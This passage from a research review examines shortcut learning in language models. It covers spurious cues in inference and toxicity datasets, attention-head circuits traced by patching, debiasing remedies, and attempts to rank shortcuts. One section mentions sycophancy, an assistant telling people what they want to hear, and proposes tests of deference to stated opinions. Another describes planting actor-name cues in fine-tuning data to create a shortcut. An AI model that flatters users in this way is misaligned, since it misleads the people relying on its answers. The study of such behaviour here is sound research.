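On sentiment, BERT used none of the 13 features that Ravuru and Srivastava could test. Five came from short film-review sentences and eight from longer reviews, and all were sentiment words such as "terrible" and "superb". Removing them changed the probability by less than one point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result, reasoning that sentiment words express the label itself.

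But this test could hardly have produced a different result. An edit that removes "terrible" has to keep the review negative, so it must express the same opinion in other words, and a model that relied on sentiment words could use those instead. The result shows that BERT doesn't need the particular words on the list. To find out whether it relies on sentiment words when it shouldn't, researchers would have to put them in reviews with the opposite sentiment, as in "I expected a terrible film and loved it".

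On CivilComments, BERT and RoBERTa used all ten features. Seven concern race, religion, sexual orientation or related social issues, and the others are derogatory words, interjections and frequent use of "you". When edits removed features jointly, the probability of "toxic" fell by 24 to 67 points, far more than the changes on MNLI. The joint removal probably explains much of the difference, since a comment that loses both an insult and a group name contains much less evidence of toxicity. When edits removed one feature at a time, BERT still used all of them except interjections.

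The largest fall, 67 points for BERT, came from removing derogatory words such as "idiot". These words express toxicity much as "terrible" expresses a bad opinion, so it is inconsistent to call one kind of word spurious and the other part of the label. The results for group names are more informative, because naming a religion doesn't make a comment abusive.

### RoBERTa's advantage on overlap and its deficit on toxicity

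Warstadt and colleagues found with versions of RoBERTa that more pretraining makes models more likely to use linguistic features, but the extra pretraining may not help with group names. *UNMASK* allows a comparison of BERT and RoBERTa after ordinary fine-tuning, with three training runs of each.

| Test | BERT (%) | RoBERTa (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, all examples | 52.4 | 74.5 |
| HANS, non-entailed pairs for the shared-words rule | 9.5 | 80.5 |
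| MNLI, worst group by label and negation | 62.1 | 71.3 |
| CivilComments, worst group by label and identity | 59.0 | 55.7 |

RoBERTa does much better on HANS and slightly worse on toxicity. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that stronger pretraining overcomes the overlap shortcut but does not separate identity from toxicity. They suggest it may even make a model absorb demographic shortcuts more deeply.

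The first conclusion is reasonable for these two models. The gap on CivilComments is nearly four times its standard error, so chance differences between runs probably don't explain it. RoBERTa also leads on MNLI's worst group, so the contrast doesn't depend entirely on comparing HANS accuracy with worst-group accuracy. But that group contains only 87 examples, and its accuracy varied by four or five points between runs.

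The suggestion about deeper absorption has much less support. BERT's worst group on CivilComments is *toxic* comments that mention Christians. A model that treated every group name as a sign of toxicity would classify those comments correctly and misclassify harmless ones. BERT's low score there means that it labels too many toxic comments harmless, perhaps because most comments in the dataset are harmless. If RoBERTa has the same weakness, its lower score could simply mean that it labels comments toxic less often than BERT does.

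The edits also suggest that RoBERTa relies on group names about as much as BERT does. For six of the seven features about social groups and issues, removing the feature lowered RoBERTa's probability of "toxic" slightly less than BERT's, and for the seventh the two drops were almost equal. Comparing these two models can't isolate the effect of pretraining in any case, because they differ in training method as well as in the amount and type of text.

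The best debiasing method also differed between the tasks. On HANS, a form of product of experts worked best for BERT, raising accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%. On CivilComments, retraining only BERT's final layer on balanced groups worked best, raising worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. The same retraining on MNLI made BERT's predictions about 60% less sensitive to the edits but lowered worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 37.9%, so reducing sensitivity to a spurious feature doesn't guarantee better accuracy.

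### Stated opinions and authority

A person's opinion can be useful evidence. A pharmacist who says two drugs interact is probably right, and an assistant should take that into account. But the opinion doesn't make the drugs interact, so it is a spurious feature when the label is the true answer. When the label is a rating, however, a rater may mark an answer down for contradicting them. Agreement then affects the label, and it is a shortcut only relative to what the developers wanted the ratings to measure. Dialect labels raise the same difficulty.

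Ravuru and Srivastava looked for cues in RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers. They ran only the discovery and statistical steps, so their results are correlations in the data and don't show what any reward model uses. Apologetic language had an odds ratio of 25.5 with the preferred answer in the safety questions, and a phrase offering to help "step by step" had one of 22.7 in mathematics. In one subset, answers of over 300 words tended to be rejected, which is another case where length predicts the label. In a subset about following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate cues passed the statistical step.

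They liken the safety result to *sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The comparison is doubtful, since refusing a request is hardly a way of agreeing with the person who made it, and refusal is the right answer to many unsafe requests. None of the features they list compares an answer with an opinion in the prompt. Their method would struggle to find a feature that does, because code that matches and counts words can't reliably tell whether two passages agree.

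To test deference directly, researchers could ask an assistant the same question with opposite opinions attached, vary the expertise the person claims, and repeat this across subjects. If the answers shifted similarly towards the stated opinion in mathematics, medicine and politics, that would suggest a single shortcut that carries over between subjects.

Social cues may behave less uniformly than lexical ones. Tülu 3's tendency to reject true claims about inventions, which is almost the reverse of deference, depended on a small part of its training data and on whether other exchanges came before the claim. Deference could be just as sensitive to the data and the setting.

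## Whether different shortcuts use the same model components and yield to the same remedies

Shortcuts that look unrelated in a model's answers could still depend on the same few parts of its network. Researchers can test this directly by locating the parts behind one shortcut, disabling them, and checking whether other shortcuts weaken too. Remedies give indirect evidence, because training that weakens one shortcut might also weaken others that share its components.

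### Attention heads, feed-forward layers and activation patching

Models such as GPT-2 and BERT split a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token as a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each with several *attention heads* and one *feed-forward layer* that add to the numbers. An attention head moves information from one token to another, for example from an actor's name to the end of a prompt, where GPT-2 makes its prediction. A feed-forward layer works on each token separately and can add stored information, such as facts associated with a name.

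Because the model adds these contributions together, researchers can measure how far each one pushes the prediction towards a label. With two labels, A and B, they use the *logit difference*

LD(z) = z · (w_A − w_B)

where z is the output of one component, and w_A and w_B are the lists of numbers the model uses to score the two labels. A positive value favours A and a negative one favours B.

A component may push the prediction towards a label because of legitimate evidence in the text, so researchers also need to test whether it responds to the spurious feature. *Activation patching* does this with three runs of the model. In the first, the model processes a text that contains the feature. In the second, it processes a copy with the feature replaced, and researchers store each component's output. In the third, it processes the original text again, but researchers replace one component's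 output with the stored one. If the prediction moves towards that of the copy, the component carried some of the feature's effect. A refinement called *path patching* also controls which later components receive the substituted output, so researchers can trace a chain of components, or *circuit*.

### A circuit for actors' names

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used path patching to study a shortcut they had planted. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify two-sentence extracts from film reviews. Of two arbitrarily chosen actors' names, one appeared only in favourable reviews and the other only in unfavourable ones. The names were in only 0.3% of the training reviews, but putting one in a test review of the opposite sentiment lowered accuracy from 77% by an average of 33 points.

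The patching replaced the planted name with a random one of the same gender and number of tokens. In the model examined most closely, three late attention heads had the largest direct effect on the label. The main one was head 11.2, which is head 2 of layer 11 (GPT-2 numbers its 12 layers from 0). It attended more to the planted name than to random names, and it pushed the output more strongly towards a label when the planted name was present.

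Tracing back from these heads led mostly to feed-forward layers, especially the first. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that early layers add information associated with the name, which the late heads then use to produce a label. The patching supports this order, but the idea that early layers add this information comes partly from other research on how models retrieve facts.

They then measured how much of the effect this circuit explains. They gave the model reviews with a random name and inserted only the circuit's activations from a run with the unfavourable actor's name. In positive reviews, the actor's name lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 63.5%, and the circuit's activations alone lowered it to 72.1%, which they report as 57% of the effect. In negative reviews, where the actor's name raises accuracy, the circuit's activations reproduced 69% of the gain. A substantial part of the effect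 must therefore come from other parts of the model.

Finally, they switched off the heads that wrote the label. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Reviews | Name in the review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Favourable actor | 97.7 | 89.4 |
| Positive | Original name | 82.5 | 82.2 |
| Positive | Unfavourable actor | 62.9 | 81.4 |
| Negative | Favourable actor | 31.6 | 61.8 |
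| Negative | Original name | 72.5 | 73.1 |
| Negative | Unfavourable actor | 88.7 | 74.8 |

The average loss of accuracy from a misleading name fell from 30 points to 6. Nearly all of the remaining loss came from negative reviews containing the favourable actor's name.

Eshuijs and colleagues don't report the effect of switching off the same number of random heads. Accuracy on reviews with their original names barely changed, so the heads they chose probably had a special role in the shortcut. The small change also fits the view that spurious features differ in kind, since an actor's name is irrelevant to the verdict. Switching off the heads that respond to "not" would probably reduce accuracy more.

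### Different names in the same kind of model

The experiments used only names as planted shortcuts, but each name is a separate shortcut, and the patching was repeated with several of them. The table lists the three most influential heads for each name.

| Names planted in training | Name tested | Most influential heads |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Freeman, Adam Sandler | Adam Sandler | 10.10, 10.0, 11.6 |
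| Morgan Freeman, Adam Sandler | Morgan Freeman | 11.1, 10.6, 11.2 |
| Meryl Streep, Kristen Stewart | Kristen Stewart | 11.2, 11.1, 10.6 |
| Tom Hanks, Nicolas Cage | Nicolas Cage | 11.2, 10.0, 10.6 |
| Cate Blanchett, Megan Fox | Megan Fox | 11.2, 9.8, 11.3 |

All of these heads are in the last three layers, and head 11.2 appears in four of the five rows. That is far more agreement than chance would produce. But all the models started from the same pretrained GPT-2 and used the same prompt with the same two label tokens, so head 11.2 may have been suited to producing those labels from the start.

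The first two rows appear to describe the same model, since the training settings match, but they list no heads in common. A list of three heads omits smaller contributions, and the two names shift predictions towards opposite labels, which may require different heads. Even so, two shortcuts of the same type in one model don't necessarily depend on the same heads.

Names that appeared often in training also produced a circuit with a few strong components, while rarer names involved more components. Two shortcuts could therefore appear to use different components partly because one was more common in the training data.

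Eshuijs and colleagues found a hint that late heads also respond to other cues. Their method selects the heads that contribute most to a label and traces their output back to words in the text. In a review with no planted name, it gave its highest score to the end of the rating "4/10", a known shortcut in film reviews, and in another review it highlighted "good". If the same heads respond to names, ratings and "good", they may turn any kind of evidence into a label. But the method doesn't necessarily select the heads that handled the names.

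### Shared heads in tasks without shortcuts

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) compares heads across datasets more systematically. In-context learning is when a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. The study looked for two kinds of head, one that recognises which labels are possible, such as "positive" and "negative", and one that learns which inputs go with which label.

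Working mainly with Llama3-8B, they ranked the heads on each of seven datasets, including SNLI and two sets of film reviews. They then took the top 3% for each dataset and measured the overlap between each pair of datasets as

J = heads in both lists / heads in either list

Two random lists of that size would have a J of about 0.015. Heads that recognise the label set overlapped more across datasets than heads that learn the mapping.

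Yang and colleagues also switched off heads, using random heads as a control. Without the label-set heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the mapping heads, accuracy fell by about 30%, but most answers were still valid labels.

By analogy, different shortcuts might share the late heads that write the label but use separate components to detect each cue. The analogy is limited because the study doesn't concern shortcuts, and a model needs to recognise the possible labels whether or not it uses one. The label-set heads also seem tied to particular words. When Yang and colleagues replaced labels such as "negative" with arbitrary tokens such as "0", switching off those heads had much less effect. Two shortcuts could therefore share heads just because their datasets use the same label words.

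Closely related tasks can also use mostly different components. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied how language models close one, two, three or four brackets in computer code. Of the 1,024 attention heads in CodeLlama-7b, 27 favoured the right answer at least 70% of the time for exactly one of these cases. Six did so for two cases, none for three and one for all four. The 70% threshold may make the heads look more specialised than they are, since a head that scored 69% on a second case would count as useful for only one.

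### A test across shortcuts and datasets

None of these studies disables the components behind one shortcut and then measures how much the model relies on a different shortcut in another dataset. That would be the most direct test of whether shortcuts share components.

Researchers could train one model on both MNLI and CivilComments, then use activation patching on MNLI to find the heads through which word overlap raises the probability of entailment. They would switch those heads off and measure how much a group name still raises the probability of "toxic" in CivilComments. As a control, they would repeat the measurement with the same number of random heads from the same layers switched off instead.

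Suppose that a group name normally raises the probability by 20 points. If removing the overlap heads cut that rise to 8 points, but removing random heads cut it only to 18, the two shortcuts would share some components. If both cut it to about 18, there would be no sign of sharing. Researchers should also run the test in reverse, starting with the heads for group names, because the overlap heads might matter for group names even if the main group-name heads don't matter for overlap.

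Several precautions would be necessary:

- The two tasks should use different label words, or shared label-writing heads could be mistaken for a shared shortcut.
- Accuracy on examples without either cue should stay about the same, because general damage to the model would weaken almost any shortcut.
- Researchers should repeat the training several times, since the most influential heads vary between models.

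An experiment that finds no shared component could have missed one, because later attention heads can compensate for disabled ones, as Eshuijs and colleagues note. Even if shortcuts do use separate components, they could still arise from the same learning bias.

### Removing hypothesis cues from SNLI

Remedies have had more testing across datasets than components have. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, trained models on SNLI in a way that discourages them from using the hypothesis alone, then tested them on 12 other sets of inference data. Their training objective is roughly to maximise

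log p(y | P, H) − log p(y | H)

where P is the premise, H the hypothesis and y the correct label. The first term rewards the model for predicting the label from both sentences. The second penalises it when the hypothesis alone gives the label away.

One version of the method estimates the second term with a hypothesis-only classifier and trains the main model to make that classifier fail. It beat ordinary training on 9 of the 12 test sets, though eight of the gains were 2 points or less. The largest gain, 6.5 points, was on SPR, whose hypothesis cues are very different from SNLI's. The gains on MNLI, which has similar cues, were below 2 points. This pattern is consistent with SNLI's shortcuts carrying over to other datasets, since they should do the most harm where the correlations behind them don't recur. But the experiment measures only accuracy, so it can't show whether the training also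 weakened other kinds of shortcut, such as word overlap.

A second version pairs hypotheses with random premises. It helped on only five test sets, but some of its gains were much larger. The four largest gains are suspect because they brought accuracy close to what a model would get by always giving the most common label. The last column of the table below repeats the figures from Poliak's earlier comparison of datasets.

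| Test set | Ordinary training (%) | Random premises (%) | Most common label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 25.6 | 56.8 | 56.9 |
| ADD-1 | 66.2 | 83.5 | 85.3 |
| SPR | 52.5 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| FN+ | 50.9 | 57.0 | 57.5 |

The model selected for ADD-1 scored only about 35% on SNLI, which is what guessing would give. It had probably stopped distinguishing the labels. A model can therefore score higher on another dataset because it has become less capable in a way that happens to suit that dataset.

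Belinkov and colleagues also tuned the strength of each method separately for each test set, using development data from that set. Ordinary training has no such setting, so the comparison favours the new methods, and this alone could explain the smallest gains.

### Training against one shortcut at a time

Mikula and colleagues directly measured how a remedy for one shortcut affects others. They trained BERT on SQuAD with three debiasing methods, applying each to one spurious feature at a time. Resampling repeats the rarer kind of example until the shortcut fails as often as it succeeds. LearnedMixin is a form of product of experts. Confidence regularisation trains the model to make less confident predictions on examples that are easy for a biased model.

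In the cases where each method most reduced reliance on its target feature, reliance on the other features rose on average, by a reported 0.31 for confidence regularisation, 0.38 for resampling and 0.6 for LearnedMixin. The paper doesn't make the unit clear, so the direction is more informative than the size.

The rise in reliance on the other features suggests that these shortcuts compete, so that a model that loses one cue relies more on the others. Similarly, the toxicity classifier made more errors on neutral group names after training against swear words. If the shortcuts shared components and the training had weakened those components, reliance on the other features should have fallen. But competing shortcuts could still share components, because a model could stop detecting one cue and still pass the others through the same late heads.

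Competition between shortcuts is consistent with the view that models tend to learn whichever useful feature is easiest to extract. When one feature becomes less useful, the model should switch to the next easiest. Training against shortcuts one at a time would then be slow, and the order in which new ones appeared might indicate which features the model tends to rely on.

### A remedy that works on several tasks

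Some remedies don't require researchers to name a shortcut in advance. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, propose one called InterpoLL. It first trains a very small model and treats the training examples that model gets wrong as ones where shortcuts fail. When the main model then processes an ordinary example i, the method replaces its representation with

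z = (1 − λ) f(x_i) + λ f(x_j)

where f(x) is the model's representation of a text, x_j is a random example that has the same label but that the small model got wrong, and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. At least half of the mixture therefore comes from the original example. The aim is to dilute the features behind the shortcut while leaving the label correct.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs of BERT.

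| Training data and test | Ordinary training | InterpoLL |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, tested on HANS | 62.4 | 75.6 |
| Fact checking, tested on a challenge set | 55.9 | 68.7 |
| Paraphrases, tested on a challenge set | 33.8 | 56.9 |
| CivilComments, minority examples | 63.5 | 73.9 |

InterpoLL beat nine other remedies on all four tests, whereas in *UNMASK* the best remedy for inference was not the best one for toxicity. InterpoLL's success on word overlap and group names might suggest that the two shortcuts share a mechanism.

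A further experiment suggests that InterpoLL's benefit doesn't depend on the usual overlap and negation shortcuts. Korakakis and colleagues deleted from MNLI's training data the entailed pairs with high word overlap and the contradictions with negation in the hypothesis. Ordinary training then scored 54.3% on HANS and InterpoLL scored 71.9%. This gap of 17.6 points is larger than the 13.2 points with the full training data.

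Deleting all the entailed pairs with high overlap reverses the correlation between overlap and entailment, because every remaining pair with high overlap has another label. The same happens with negation and contradiction. Korakakis and colleagues nevertheless present the test as having no known shortcut that is easy to learn. The reversal probably helps explain why accuracy on normal MNLI examples fell from 84.9% to 58.9% with ordinary training. InterpoLL may have done better partly by resisting the reversed correlations.

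### Hard examples as the common factor

Many remedies work by giving more weight to examples where a shortcut fails. Such a remedy can weaken several shortcuts even if they share no model components.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples. The overlap rule gives the wrong answer in 50 of them, and the negation rule gives the wrong answer in another 50. A small model gets all 100 wrong, so a remedy counts each of them five times. The training set is now equivalent to one with 1,400 examples, and the share that contradicts each rule has risen from 5% to almost 18%. Training therefore discourages both rules more strongly, even if the model being trained implements them in entirely different attention heads.

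InterpoLL mixes representations instead of repeating examples, but Korakakis and colleagues say this has a similar effect because it makes the features of rarer examples more common. It also selects examples very broadly, by taking those the small model gets wrong. These errors included 95.1% of the known minority examples in MNLI and 96.8% of those in CivilComments, but they would also include examples that are hard for other reasons, such as a rare word or a wrong label.

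An experiment with wrong labels supports this explanation. Korakakis and colleagues gave 5% of the training examples incorrect labels, and four earlier remedies then did worse than ordinary training on both MNLI and CivilComments. Methods that emphasise hard examples would be expected to do worse, because mislabelled examples are also hard. InterpoLL did much better. But these results need checking, because ordinary training's accuracy on MNLI also fell from 84.9% to 41.8%, which is surprisingly far for so little noise.

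In Mikula and colleagues' results, the choice of remedy mattered far more than the shortcut it targeted. Confidence regularisation raised BERT's score on Natural Questions by between 3.9 and 7.5 points, whichever of six features it targeted. LearnedMixin lowered the score for all six, by between 6.4 and 21.4 points. Making a model less confident may help on unfamiliar questions in general.

A remedy can also succeed without changing the components that detect a cue. Korakakis and colleagues measured how easily a classifier could extract three features from models trained on MNLI, using the same kind of compression score as Joshi and colleagues. A higher score means easier extraction. For word overlap, the score was 2.9 after ordinary training and between 2.7 and 4.5 after the ten remedies. InterpoLL had the lowest score, but its difference of 0.2 from ordinary training is smaller than the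 variation between runs. Most of the remedies made models more accurate on HANS while leaving overlap at least as easy to extract.

A better test would separate the effect of one shortcut's counterexamples from the effect of hard examples in general. Researchers could train one model with extra examples that contradict only the overlap shortcut, and another with equally hard examples that contradict no known shortcut. If the first model also relied less on the negation shortcut than the second, that would be better evidence that the two shortcuts have something in common.

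## What would establish a hierarchy of shortcuts and a unified account

A hierarchy of shortcuts could be a classification of patterns, the order in which models prefer them, or a ranking by how widely they transfer. Evidence for one does little to support the others.

*ShortcutLens* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that searches a dataset for patterns of one or two words that predict the label and arranges them in a tree. One pattern is "the", any other word and then "will", as in "The men will all leave". Allowing any verb in place of "will" gives a broader pattern, which becomes the parent of the first. For each pattern, the tool reports how many examples match it and what share of those examples have the most common label among them.

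The tree shows how patterns in the data relate to each other, but not which ones a model uses. A parent pattern can also predict a label well when one of its children does not. In a Chinese dataset about spatial descriptions, 87% of the 143 examples containing a noun followed by "left" had the same label, but the more specific pattern "temple left" predicted that label poorly.

A hierarchy could rank shortcuts by preference (which cue a model follows when two cues point to different labels) or by transfer (how strongly each shortcut carries over to other datasets). Most published rankings are by preference and describe models that are now several generations old.

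### Rankings from prompted models

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 prompts with 16 labelled examples that fitted two rules equally well. In one case, all the positive reviews were about films and all the negative ones were about restaurants. They then tested the model on 1,200 examples where the two rules gave different answers, such as favourable restaurant reviews.

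For MNLI, one rule was always whether the premise entails the hypothesis, and the other was a cue. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the cue for the original GPT-3 and for a version trained to follow instructions.

| Cue | Original GPT-3 (%) | Instruction-trained GPT-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Genre (government or telephone) | 89.1 | 39.5 |
| Genre (government or fiction) | 87.9 | 28.7 |
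| Word overlap | 69.5 | 39.2 |
| Length of hypothesis | 52.3 | 27.3 |
| Negation in hypothesis | 41.9 | 34.7 |

Kendall's tau between the two orders is 0.4. Overlap ranks above length and negation in both, but the second genre cue falls from second place to fourth. The ranking is indirect because each cue was tested against entailment, not against the other cues.

Ranking the cues by how easily a prompt changes the preference would give yet another order. When Si and colleagues prompted the instruction-trained model to use negation, it did so 28.7 points more often, but prompting it to use overlap made it do so 3.8 points less often.

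*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested eight prompted models on six cues. Three were the overlap rules from HANS. The other three came from modifying MNLI pairs by adding statements such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis, repeating phrases such as "red is red" at different positions, or rewriting the premise in biblical English. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the models.

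| Test | GPT-4 | Gemini-Pro | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI | 85.6 | 76.2 | 54.3 |
| Shared words, not entailed | 100.0 | 97.7 | 42.2 |
| Unbroken run of words, not entailed | 73.5 | 48.6 | 6.0 |
| Complete phrase, not entailed | 80.0 | 47.2 | 0.8 |
| Added negation | 54.3 | 53.1 | 54.6 |
| Repeated phrases | 67.4 | 56.2 | 55.4 |
| Biblical style | 70.0 | 62.5 | 53.8 |

GPT-4 lost more accuracy on negation than on any other cue, while Llama-2-13B lost none on negation and failed almost completely on the complete-phrase rule. Ranking the six cues by lost accuracy gives a rank correlation (tau) of −0.6 between the two models.

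Part of this disagreement may come from Llama-2-13B's general tendency to answer "entailment" rather than from the cues. It got at least 96% of the *entailed* HANS pairs right, so in two of the three tests it must have answered "entailment" to nearly everything. It also favoured that answer on ordinary MNLI pairs. The lost accuracy is also harder to compare because HANS has two labels and MNLI has three.

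Newer models also tend to favor one answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all the nouns from MNLI pairs and found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave one answer to 87% of them, compared with 52% of intact pairs. The model kept 22% of its advantage over guessing by raw accuracy, but 49% after they corrected for its preferred answer. A ranking based on raw accuracy could therefore reflect which answer a model defaults to when the input is unusual.

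The effect of a cue also depends on the task. The added negations lowered GPT-4's score by 31.3 points in inference but by only 2.8 points in sentiment classification. Word overlap caused it no errors on the first HANS test but lowered its score by 9.5 points in recognising paraphrases.

### Rankings from trained models

Most of these prompted models were trained on data that isn't public, so researchers can't tell how well each cue predicted the label in that data. A model might rely on negation more than overlap only because negation was the better predictor. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting cues in the training data.

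Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted five cues in Yelp reviews and in short texts labelled with emotions. The first was the word "honestly", which they added to no one-star reviews, 25% of two-star reviews, and so on up to all five-star reviews. The other four cues followed the same schedule. One used synonyms of "honestly", and another was a sentence naming a country or city, such as "I wrote this review in Tokyo". For the last two, a language model rewrote the texts, in formal or casual English for one cue and in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway for the other.

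They trained a separate model for each cue and tested it on data with the same correlation and on data with the correlation reversed. The table shows the difference between the two F1 scores, in points. F1 is an accuracy measure that here weights every label equally. A larger difference means the model relies more on the cue.

| Cue | Llama-2-7B, Yelp | Llama-2-7B, emotions | Llama-2-13B, Yelp | Llama-2-13B, emotions | Llama-3-8B, Yelp | Llama-3-8B, emotions |
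|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 4.2 | 32.0 | 56.2 | 11.0 | 9.9 | 22.9 |
| Synonyms | 5.9 | 8.4 | 14.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 19.1 |
| Country or city | 4.3 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Formal or casual | 3.0 | 35.9 | 10.0 | 36.7 | 25.1 | 31.5 |
| Author's style | 5.4 | 31.3 | 13.4 | 34.0 | 8.4 | 36.7 |

If learning favoured the same features everywhere, each model should rank the cues similarly on both datasets. The tau between datasets is −0.6 for Llama-2-7B, 0 for Llama-2-13B and 0.4 for Llama-3-8B. Rankings from different models are fairly similar on the emotions data, with a tau between 0.6 and 0.8, but not on Yelp, where tau ranges from −0.8 to 0.2.

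These figures are weak evidence against a stable order. Llama-2-7B's five differences on Yelp are all within three points of each other, so chance could easily have reordered them. Rewriting a text may also remove some of the evidence for its correct label. On emotions data with the usual correlation, BERT was 91.4% accurate when the cue was "honestly" but only 73.7% when it was the author's style. In texts with style cues, the other evidence for the label was therefore weaker, although all five cues predicted the label equally well.

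The training method can also change the order. On Yelp, the country-or-city cue lowered the score of A2R, which selects whole sentences as evidence, by only 0.4 points. That cue is a separate sentence, so A2R could discard it. A2R did worse than ordinary BERT when the cue was style, which runs through the whole text.

*The Reliability Paradox* (Bihani and Rayz, 2024) offers a broader comparison of cues based on vocabulary and cues based on grammar. Bihani and Rayz trained five models on each of eight datasets and looked for predictions where at least one of the three most influential words was also among the words most strongly associated with the predicted label. Between 51% and 97% of predictions met this test. They called a prediction "grammar-cued" if all of these shared words were function words or punctuation, and "lexicon-cued" if at least one was a content word.

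Lexicon-cued predictions were more common for news topics, film reviews and question types, while grammar-cued ones were more common for hate speech and irony. So even these two broad kinds of shortcut had no consistent order across tasks. The definitions also favour the lexicon category, since a prediction based on both "awesome" and an exclamation mark counts as lexicon-cued. "Grammar" here excludes word order and sentence structure, so the comparison doesn't cover syntactic cues like those in HANS.

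The question-answering experiment by Shinoda and colleagues comes closest to a fair comparison of cues, because every shortcut solved every training example. The models' preferences still changed during training. On multiple-choice questions, they first used word overlap and only later preferred the word most associated with correct options. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that pretrained models can already detect overlap but need hundreds of training steps to learn a word's association with the label. *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021) also reports that models learn shortcuts earlier in training than they learn to recognise paraphrases. Researchers who rank shortcuts should therefore report when in training they measured them.

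### Newer experiments on conflicting cues

Several 2026 studies have better designs for ranking cues, though they use speech and images. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of six models that judge recordings. The recording stays the same while one or both of two other sources of information point to the wrong answer. Presenting each source alone shows how often it misleads a model, and presenting both shows which has more influence when they disagree.

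A model may also give some weight to each cue instead of choosing one. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an experiment in which six models estimated the position of a mark on a line from a picture and a written description that disagreed slightly. Their estimates showed how much weight they gave each cue. All six gave the picture more weight when it was more reliable, and a fixed ranking of the cues would have hidden this.

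*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) introduces a benchmark that controls how often a cue misleads. A question about a photo counts as misleading if it asks about an absent object and the photo contains at least two objects that usually appear with it. The benchmark draws on six datasets and includes answers from 40 models, but it ranks models rather than cues.

### A study that could establish an order

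A convincing study would plant cues, set them against each other and test models on several datasets. Researchers could start with eight cues, including lexical, syntactic and social ones, and plant each in a random 5% of the training examples in four datasets.

The cues need to be equally predictive in every dataset. Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*, define the predictivity of a planted cue as

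ρ(s) = P(Y = y_s | S = s)

which is the probability that an example with cue s has the label y_s associated with it. They set this value when building their test sets, so they can vary it at will.

Keeping ρ constant isn't enough when datasets have different numbers of labels. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples with equally common labels, and a cue appears in 100 examples with ρ = 0.9. The odds ratio is about 11 if there are two labels and about 24 if there are three. The simplest solution is to give every task the same number of labels.

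Each cue should also be paired with each label in turn. A pretrained model may already associate a group name with hostility, so it would learn to link that name to "toxic" faster than to "harmless". Rotating the labels would separate how easily the model learns the cue itself from the effect of associations it formed in pretraining.

Negation is difficult to plant because it usually changes the right answer. Adding "and green is not red" leaves the answer unchanged, but it turns a necessary feature into an irrelevant one. The study would need a separate set of natural examples for necessary features, and it shouldn't combine them with the planted examples in one ranking.

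The next step is to train many models. Ten runs for each combination of four datasets and three pretrained models would produce 120. Repeated runs are necessary because identical training on MNLI can produce very different results on HANS. Three pretrained models are necessary because agreement between datasets might otherwise reflect only the biases of one model, such as RoBERTa.

Researchers would then put two cues into the same test example. If the correct label is neutral, one cue could point to entailment and the other to contradiction, so the model's answer would show which cue had more influence. Eight cues form 28 pairs. If a model follows overlap over negation, negation over a group name, and the group name over overlap, these cues cannot be ranked, even if each result is stable. For prompted models, the scores should also be corrected for any tendency to favor one answer regardless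 of the input.

Finally, researchers would test every model on every dataset, including versions where the cues don't predict the label. Haroon recommends testing on at least one other dataset and controlling for length. To measure carry-over, researchers should compare a model's answers to the same text with and without the cue.

### An invented example with four cues

Suppose a smaller version of this study uses four cues and two datasets, A and B. The second and third columns give the percentage of conflicts between cues in which a model follows each cue over the others. The last column gives the change in the probability that a model trained on A assigns to the cue's associated label when researchers add the cue to texts from B.

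| Cue | Conflicts won in A (%) | Conflicts won in B (%) | Carry-over from A to B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 80 | 78 | 5 |
| Negation | 60 | 45 | 12 |
| Sentence template | 40 | 52 | 9 |
| Group name | 20 | 25 | 15 |

The orders of preference in A and B are the same except that negation and the template swap places. The four cues form six pairs, and five of them are in the same order in both, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

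That agreement is weak evidence, because four cues can appear in only 24 orders. Two random rankings agree completely one time in 24 and differ by at most one swap of adjacent cues four times in 24, so a tau of at least 0.67 would arise by chance one time in six. With eight cues, a tau of 0.71 or more would arise by chance only about 0.7% of the time. More datasets also help, since three random rankings of four cues agree completely only one time in 576.

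Noisy measurements prevent perfect agreement between rankings, so researchers should compare rankings from separate sets of runs on A alone before concluding that A and B produce different orders. If negation and the template also swap places between those sets, their swap between A and B is weak evidence that the orders differ.

The carry-over column gives nearly the opposite order (tau = −0.67). Group names win the fewest conflicts in A but have the largest effect in B. This example shows some sign of a hierarchy of preference, but that hierarchy would poorly predict which shortcuts cause problems elsewhere.

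### Facts that a unified account has to explain

A unified account would have to explain several facts that no single view handles well.

Some correlations, such as those for overlap and negation, appear in both SNLI and SICK even though the two datasets were built with different protocols. The view that features differ in kind explains this best, although MPE's lack of a clear negation cue suggests that writers' habits matter too.

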